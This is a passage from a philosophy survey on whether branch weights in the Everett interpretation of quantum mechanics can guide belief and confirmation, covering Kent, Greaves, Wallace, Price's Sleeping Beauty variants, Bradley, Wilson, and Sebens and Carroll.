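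In the *qualia-enhancing* universe, each press creates one successor on the 0 branch and one on the 1 branch, but everyone on the 0 branch has sensations three times as intense, without noticing any change. Pain and pleasure matter more there, so an informed agent might reasonably weigh the branches at ¾ and ¼ when she chooses. After 100 presses, branches with between 70 and 80 zeros carry about 80% of the total weight. But only about one inhabitant in 25,000 lives on such a branch, and most see roughly equal numbers of zeros and ones. Kent calls the measure that guides choice a *caring measure*. Testing a theory requires an *explanatory counting measure*, which would explain why we should expect to see some frequencies and not others. Kent argues that Wallace's derivation supplies at most a caring measure.

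An Everettian could postulate that Born weights do both jobs. Kent compares this to a scientist, Alice, adding to her theory the postulate that only people who agree with her matter for testing it. Alice would find her theory confirmed, but Kent objects that "it wouldn't be science."

### A possible Everettian reply

Greaves wrote her 2007 paper before Kent published his examples, so the reply that follows is a reconstruction that draws partly on her arguments.

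The weightless universe is misleading because its inhabitants can adjust their weights to fit any data. In quantum mechanics, the way an experimenter prepares an electron fixes its amplitudes. If the theory assigns "up" a weight of 0.8 and she sees up in 20 of 100 measurements, she cannot keep the theory and change the weight to 0.2, so her credence in the theory falls. Some observers will still be misled, but unlike in the weightless universe, not everyone will find the same theory confirmed.

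The decorative universe doesn't meet the condition in Greaves's conditional, since nobody there has a reason to base choices on the numbers in the sky. The example therefore leaves open whether weights that do guide choice can also guide belief.

The example of the qualia-enhancing universe is harder to answer, because its weights can guide choice. The best response seems to be that they guide only some choices. Tripled sensations on the 0 branch give an agent a reason to care more about pain and pleasure there, but not to care three times as much whether her successor there has true beliefs. The Deutsch–Wallace argument, by contrast, does not depend on what the reward is. If it works for money, it should work for true beliefs, and Greaves's argument from the value of good beliefs then succeeds.

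Greaves discusses an objection from the philosopher Tim Maudlin, who asks why an experimenter's concern for a branch yesterday should affect what its inhabitants believe today. Much of our evidence comes from measurements made before we were born, when we could not have cared about any branch. Greaves answers that someone who has branched but not yet looked at the result is uncertain in the ordinary sense about what happened on her branch. An Everettian can link weight to credence at that point, either as a basic principle or by a symmetry argument, without mentioning anyone's earlier preferences. The arguments about planning ahead are then a check that an agent's choices before branching fit her beliefs afterwards.

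This answers Kent's demand for a measure of evidence that does not come from caring. But it gives up some of what Greaves had promised, because the link between weight and credence now needs its own justification. The answer would also be awkward for Wallace, who thinks symmetry arguments succeed only where no fact about the result breaks the symmetry. After the split, each branch contains such a fact, so by his account the argument is weaker at the point where Greaves's answer relies on it.

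Adlam (2015), in *The Problem of Confirmation in the Everett Interpretation*, goes further and calls the interpretation incoherent. Physicists reached quantum mechanics by reasoning from experiments, and she argues that in an Everettian universe such reasoning could not be expected to lead to true beliefs. In her view, decision theory doesn't help, since it shows at most that it is rational to *act as if* the weights were probabilities. She also objects that updating over histories treats them as distinct before they split, although nothing physical about the experimenter at that time picks out one of them. Her distinction between acting and believing is fair, but incoherence seems too strong a charge. She exempts one-world chances because guiding belief is part of what "probability" means, and Wallace could say the same of weights if playing the role of probability is enough to make them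 probabilities.

### Is the Deutsch–Wallace theorem redundant?

Dawid and Thébault (2014), in *Against the empirical viability of the Deutsch–Wallace–Everett approach to quantum mechanics*, grant Wallace the theorem and ask what would happen if experiments conflicted with the Born rule. If physicists discovered a radioactive isotope that decayed according to some other statistical rule, R, the discovery would count heavily against textbook quantum mechanics. But if the Everett interpretation is true, branches with those results exist anyway, so the results would not contradict it. They also would not refute the principles of rationality behind the theorem, because its defenders do not base those principles on experiment.

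The two philosophers compare this with a theory about heaven. According to the theory, the chance of an afterlife is one in a million, but anyone who bet on it will receive a million pounds there, while anyone who bet against it will receive one pound. Nobody collects if there is no afterlife, so it is rational to bet on one. Discovering that there is no afterlife would not refute the theory, which implied only that the bet was a good one.

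An Everettian might also require bets to respect what we have learned from past frequencies. For the isotope, past frequencies support R and the theorem supports the Born rule, so the two conflict. Where the frequencies match the Born rule, they are already enough to identify the right bets, and the theorem seems redundant. March, who framed the argument as a dilemma, reports that James Read, Harvey Brown and Gal Ben Porath have endorsed it in part. They think the theorem matters mainly to someone who believes the Everett interpretation without any statistical evidence, and such people are rare.

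Dawid and Thébault accept that Greaves and Myrvold avoid the conflict, since the agents in their account learn the weights from data. But they think the account therefore loses most of its scientific interest. They compare it to a theory of gases that omits Newton's force law and instead adds the observed distribution of molecular speeds. Its predictions would be correct, but one could have added any other distribution just as easily.

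March replied in 2023 that the conflict disappears once we state the theorem properly. It does not instruct people who believe the Everett interpretation to bet by the Born rule whatever they see. It constrains a conditional credence:

Cr(E | Everett, ψ) = the Born weight of E in state ψ

Suppose a decay within the next hour has a Born weight of 0.8 but a probability of 0.5 according to R. An experimenter who has watched many of these atoms might now have a credence of 0.01 in the Everettian account and 0.99 in a theory that incorporates R. Her betting rate is 0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.5, or about 0.503. She satisfies the theorem, and her betting rate is still very close to the frequencies she has observed. Only someone who had ruled out every alternative from the start would continue to bet at 0.8, and Bayesian updating could not change such a person's mind in a single world either.

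This seems to answer the charge of conflict completely. It also fits the undecided agent better than the original theorem did. March notes that Wallace proved a result of this kind in 2012, his "Everettian epistemic theorem", for an agent who is unsure whether the Everett interpretation is true.

March argues that the theorem isn't redundant, because it supplies the theory's prediction. Greaves and Myrvold's agents learn "weights" that guide their bets, whereas squared amplitudes are weights in the sense of physical quantities. Greaves and Myrvold's conditions don't imply that these are the same numbers. Without that link, an experimenter who learned that she should bet on up at 0.8 would have learned nothing about whether quantum mechanics is true. She might notice that the two kinds of weight have matched so far, but she would still need a reason to expect them to match in untried kinds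 of experiment.

March's defence relies on the theorem being sound, and Jansson's criticism of state supervenience puts that in doubt. If the theorem fails, Wallace can still fall back on a basic principle, and March grants that a theory with the Born rule as a postulate would be coherent and would not need the theorem. But the postulate would add to the bare quantum formalism, and Everettians regard avoiding such additions as one of their main advantages over rival interpretations.

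## Whether finding yourself on a branch is evidence for branching

Under Greaves's rule, the likelihood of a result on a branching theory is the result's weight. She also considers a simpler rule for the objective-deterministic reading. Since every result is certain to happen on that reading, an experimenter who sees up could set its likelihood at 1 under the branching theory and apply Bayes' rule as usual. Greaves calls this naive conditionalization.

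Suppose the experimenter has a credence of 0.01 in a branching theory and 0.99 in a one-world rival that gives each result a chance of 0.5. She makes ten measurements. Whatever sequence she sees had a probability of 1/1,024 under the rival, but was certain to occur on some branch if the branching theory is true. The odds on branching therefore rise by a factor of 1,024, from 1:99 to about 10:1, which raises her credence to about 0.91. Since any sequence would have had this effect, she could have predicted her new credence before she began. Even if her credence had started at one in 10²⁰, it would exceed one half after 67 measurements.

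Greaves treats this as a *reductio* of the rule, a consequence absurd enough to refute it. Under the rule, every event that quantum mechanics allows but does not guarantee would favour the Everett interpretation over any theory that gives the event a probability below 1. That includes the collapse version of quantum mechanics, which assigns exactly the same numbers. A collapse theory could even lose credence after a result to which it had assigned a high probability.

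Worse for Wallace, the rule assigns a likelihood of 1 both to a branching theory that gives the outcome "up" a weight of 0.9 and to one that gives it 0.1, so no number of results can favour either theory. Price describes an agent who accepts the Everett interpretation, sees heads, infers that tails has occurred on another branch, and concludes that the world as a whole is just as he predicted. If he is reasoning correctly, evidence for branching is too easy to get, and we can't get any evidence about the weights.

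### Price's sleepers

Price thinks the agent may well be reasoning correctly, because we should take all our evidence into account, including what we can infer about other branches. He defends the rule with a variant of the Sleeping Beauty puzzle.

Experimenters assign Beauty to one of two groups by tossing a fair coin, without telling her which. They put both groups to sleep from Sunday evening until Saturday morning. They wake each member of the first group once, on a randomly chosen day from Monday to Friday. They wake each member of the second group on all five days, with a drug that stops her remembering earlier awakenings. Beauty wakes and learns that it is Thursday. Everyone in the second group wakes on Thursday, but only a fifth of the first group does, so her credence that she is in the second group should apparently rise from 1/2 to 5/6.

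In the quantum version, the experimenters wake everyone only once. They choose the day for the first group from a list of random numbers drawn up in advance. For the second group, they use a quantum measurement with five equally weighted results, so each subject branches into five successors who wake on different days. The subjects all believe the Everett interpretation. One of them, Naif, wakes on Thursday and reasons, as Beauty did, that someone like him was certain to wake on Thursday if he is in the second group, but had only a one-in-five chance of doing so if he is in the first. He too moves to a credence of 5/6 that he is in the second group, and Price asks what mistake he has made.

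One might answer that before Naif learned the day, he should have given Thursday a credence of 1/5 whichever group he was in, so learning that it was Thursday would give him no evidence about his group. Price agrees, but he thinks Naif's credence should already have shifted toward the second group when he woke. On waking, Naif learned that someone in his position was awake on that day, whichever day it was, and this was five times as likely in the second group. Price says the same about Beauty.

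Price thinks one could resist either by denying that Beauty should move to 5/6 or by finding a relevant difference between her case and Naif's. He provisionally concludes that naive conditionalization is correct and that the problem is with the Everett interpretation. He then softens this by suggesting that branching theories may only be "pathological" by the standards of Bayesian confirmation. He also warns Everettians not to welcome the easy support, because it would be the same whatever the branch weights were.

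Beauty's reasoning resembles one answer to the original puzzle, which Adam Elga introduced to philosophers in 2000. The experimenters wake Beauty only on Monday if a fair coin lands heads. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of that day, and wake her again on Tuesday. "Halfers" say that when she wakes, her credence in heads should be 1/2. "Thirders" say that it should fall to 1/3, so that waking favours the hypothesis with more awakenings. An Everettian who wants to resist Price must therefore either accept the halfer answer or explain why branches are not like awakenings.

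### What an observer learns by looking

*Confirmation in a Branching World* (Darren Bradley, 2010) takes the halfer position and argues that naive conditionalization ignores how the observer got her evidence. In Bradley's example, a coin toss determines what is in an urn. If the coin landed tails, the urn contains one big ball and one small ball. If it landed heads, the urn contains a single ball, equally likely to be big or small. A small ball comes out. If the opening is too narrow for big balls, this result was certain given tails and had a probability of 1/2 given heads, so credence in tails rises from 1/2 to 2/3. If the opening admits both sizes and the urn is well shaken, the probability was 1/2 either way, and the result favours neither hypothesis.

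An observer who sees up learns that up occurs on *her* branch, not just on some branch. In a branching universe, this would be certain only if something guaranteed that she would be on an up branch. But naive conditionalization also assigns a likelihood of 1 to down, and nothing could guarantee both results to an observer who sees only one. If there are two equally weighted branches and nothing favours either, up has a probability of 1/2 under the branching theory, the same as under the collapse theory. Seeing up therefore supports neither theory over the other.

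Bradley seems right about what the observer learns, but his argument does not yet give her a likelihood. Alastair Wilson (2014), in *Everettian Confirmation and Sleeping Beauty*, points out that the two results need not be equally probable just because they are not both guaranteed. For all Bradley has shown, the probability of up could be 0.99. Bradley also defends Elga's principle that an observer should divide her credence equally among indistinguishable positions in the same possible world. Wilson calls this a "poisoned chalice" for Everettians, since it seems to require equal credence even when the weights are unequal. He prefers to argue from symmetry that if the weights are equal, nothing could explain why she sees one result and not the other. This repairs Bradley's argument for equal weights, but an experimenter comparing a weight of 0.9 with a weight of 0.1 needs a further argument.

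The argument also doesn't address the shift that Price says happens on waking. Bradley considers a version of Sleeping Beauty in which the experimenters show Beauty a piece of coloured paper. After tails, she sees red on one day and blue on the other. After heads, she sees one colour, chosen at random. One argument for 1/3 is that red was certain to appear after tails but only half likely after heads. Bradley replies that Beauty has learned that *today's* paper is red, which has a probability of 1/2 either way. This refutes that argument, but a thirder can still say that her credence should have changed before she saw the paper.

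Bradley's other reason for being a halfer is that thirders seem to get evidence for branching too easily. If waking supports the hypothesis with more awakenings, then finding yourself on a branch should support the theory with more branches. In that case, the ancients could have found overwhelming evidence for many worlds just by thinking of the theory and observing the weather.

### Whether branches are like awakenings

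Wilson accepts Bradley's conclusion about quantum mechanics but rejects the halfer answer, using an argument of Elga's. The experimenters will wake Beauty on Monday however the coin lands, so they could wait until Monday night to toss it. If she learns that it is Monday, she should give heads a credence of 1/2, because the coin is fair and nobody has tossed it yet. She should therefore give "Monday and heads" the same credence as "Monday and tails". She should also give "Monday and tails" the same credence as "Tuesday and tails", because she cannot tell those awakenings apart, so each of the three possibilities gets 1/3. A halfer who learns that it is Monday has to give heads 2/3, even though the toss is still to come.

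According to Wilson, Beauty's credence changes because she loses information overnight. On Sunday, she knows that she has no evidence about the result of the toss, so the Principal Principle requires her credence in heads to be 1/2. When she wakes, it might be Tuesday, which would mean that the coin landed tails, so she can no longer be sure that she has no evidence about the toss. An experimenter who has just made a measurement loses no comparable information, because no chance process decided whether the Everett interpretation is true. Her credence in it should therefore not change.

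This diagnosis has a drawback. If the truth of a mathematical theorem determines how many times the experimenters wake Beauty, Wilson thinks the right answer may be 1/2, even though Beauty is just as uncertain about what day it is. The diagnosis also doesn't clearly help with Naif, who is already sure of the Everett interpretation, because if a coin assigned him to his group, chance did decide whether he would branch.

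Branch weights provide a better reply to Price. When the measurement splits Naif into five successors, each has a fifth of the original branch's weight. Beauty's five awakenings all happen on the same branch, and each has that branch's full weight. If credence follows weight, Naif's waking on Thursday is no more likely in the second group than in the first, so his credence stays at 1/2, while Beauty's still moves to 5/6.

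This application to Price's case follows a rule that the philosopher Charles Sebens and the physicist Sean Carroll proposed in *Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2014). Under their rule, an observer should divide her credence among the observers she might be in proportion to the weights of their branches. Suppose a measurement has two equally weighted results, up and down, and Beauty wakes once after down but on both Monday and Tuesday after up. When she wakes, her credence in up should be 2/3. If a second measurement after up instead selects one of those days for her to wake, her credence should stay at 1/2. Thirders can therefore deny that finding oneself on a branch automatically supports branching, provided that an observer's credence should follow weight.

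### Between branching and looking

Sebens and Carroll try to derive that link for an observer whose universe has branched but who has not yet seen the result. She may know the entire quantum state without knowing which branch she is on. This self-locating uncertainty exists even on the objective-deterministic reading. In *Evidence and Uncertainty in Everett's Multiverse* (2009), Tappenden argues that uncertainty before a measurement may not affect whether the theory is acceptable, but that the possibility of uncertainty between branching and seeing the result is essential to confirmation.

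The stage between branching and learning the result is very short. Sebens and Carroll estimate that a typical apparatus decoheres in less than 10⁻²⁰ seconds, whereas a brain takes tens of milliseconds to process a thought. They and Bradley report that Wallace worried in *Epistemology Quantized* that an observer might learn the result before she has time to form any credences. Sebens and Carroll reply that she can work out afterwards what her credences should have been. They also assume that she branches as soon as anything in the universe does. One could instead say that there is a single observer until the result affects her, a view that they say Wallace later favoured in some form. On that view, it is less clear that she has anything to be uncertain about before she looks.

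Giving every branch equal credence has a strange consequence. Suppose Alice's device measures a particle, producing an up branch and a down branch of equal weight, and she has not looked at the result. Bob's device then measures a second particle on the up branch only, so there are now two up branches and one down branch. Alice's credence in down would have to drop from 1/2 to 1/3, although nothing has happened to her, her particle or her device.

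Sebens and Carroll rule this out with their *epistemic separability principle*. According to this principle, an observer's credence that she is a particular one of several observers with identical experiences should not depend on the state of their environment. In the quantum case, her credences about what a detector shows should depend only on the joint state of herself and the detector. Physicists represent that joint state with a reduced density matrix, which leaves out the rest of the universe.

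To derive equal credences for equal weights, they add a second display that shows a heart or a diamond. In wiring 1, the heart goes with up and the diamond with down. In wiring 2, the symbols are the other way round. Alice has not looked at either display. Her credences must then satisfy

P₁(up) = P₁(heart) = P₂(heart) = P₂(down) = P₁(down)

The first and third equalities hold because the heart appears on exactly those branches. The second and fourth follow from the separability principle, since the joint state of Alice and the relevant display is the same under both wirings. Up and down therefore each get 1/2. For unequal weights, they divide the heavier branch into equal parts, as the Deutsch–Wallace argument does, but their argument concerns belief rather than preference.

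The resulting credences allow tests of hypotheses about the weights. Suppose Alice gives equal credence to two possible states of her particle, one giving up a weight of 0.9 and the other 0.1. If she sees up, her credence in the first state rises to 0.9, whereas naive conditionalization would leave it at 0.5. This assumes that learning which branch she is on can give her evidence about the universe as a whole. She already knew that someone would see up in either case, and some philosophers deny that learning "I am one of those who see up" is evidence for either state. If they are right, she is no better able than Price's agent to learn about the weights from what she sees.

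The separability principle also fills much of the role that state supervenience has in Wallace's theorem. Price's Heretic, who assigns credence 1/3 to up and 2/3 to down, would reject the second equality, because she gives the heart 1/3 in wiring 1 and 2/3 in wiring 2. In a single world, anyone with a biased coin would do the same, because rewiring the display would change how likely each symbol was. The principle excludes Heretic by assuming that it does not matter which result a symbol goes with if the joint state is the same. Someone who counts branches could also object that Bob's measurement is relevant to Alice, since it creates another copy of her. Sebens and Carroll accept that the principle can be doubted and call their derivation "provisional".

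Wallace's 2006 conclusion requires that ordinary results not automatically favour branching, and that they can distinguish one set of weights from another. It does not require a solution to the original Sleeping Beauty puzzle. On his subjective-uncertainty reading, the experimenter has no reason to set the likelihood of up at 1. People who reject that reading can give a similar answer by appealing to self-locating uncertainty. In both cases, the link between weight and credence still needs a justification.

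### Doomsday and the existence of life

Two further arguments rely on the number of observers, or on there being any at all, rather than on laboratory results. According to the ordinary doomsday argument, our position among all humans is evidence that the total will be smaller, because we would be unusually early if the species had a long and populous future. Wilson (2017), in *The Quantum Doomsday Argument*, shows that branching seems to make this conclusion much worse. If the number of branches doubles ten times, there are 1,024 times as many observers at the end as at the beginning. An observer who gives equal credence to every position should conclude that the end is almost immediate.

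One can cancel this effect by giving a theory more initial credence the more observers it contains. But after ten measurements with two results each, this would favor a branching theory over a one-world theory by a factor of 1,024, the same as under naive conditionalization. Wilson instead lets credence follow weight. The total weight doesn't grow as branches divide, so later observers don't dominate. He also suggests treating branches as alternative possible worlds, so that Elga's equal-credence principle applies only within a branch. The quantum doomsday argument therefore adds little to the existing dispute. It fails if credence should follow weight, and without that assumption the Everett interpretation doesn't yield its statistical predictions anyway.

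In *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (2026), Jonathan Baxter argues that the existence of life might support branching. If almost all possible histories are lifeless and only one is actual, it is surprising that the actual one contains life. If many histories are actual, it is much less surprising that one of them does. The argument depends on life being rare, which nobody has established, and it would also support other theories with many opportunities for life, such as an infinite universe.

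Baxter considers the objection that this makes evidence for the Everett interpretation too easy to obtain. If a branch of tiny weight is enough to explain life, any freak result would seem to support the interpretation in the same way. He replies that weights determine what a typical observer should expect, whereas he is asking why there are any histories with observers at all.

Baxter still needs a reason to treat life differently from ten ups in a row, which also had to happen somewhere. Bradley's account suggests one, which is that nobody can find herself on a lifeless branch, so observations are biased towards branches with life. In Bradley's own example, seeing up would support branching if only up branches permitted life. But someone who takes the existence of observers for granted before comparing theories will not count life as evidence, and Baxter acknowledges that he has to reject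 this approach.

Baxter's argument also conflicts with Greaves's rule. Under that rule, the existence of life would support the Everett interpretation no more than it supports a collapse theory whose probabilities equal the branch weights. An Everettian who accepts Baxter's argument therefore needs one rule for the existence of life and another for the results of experiments.
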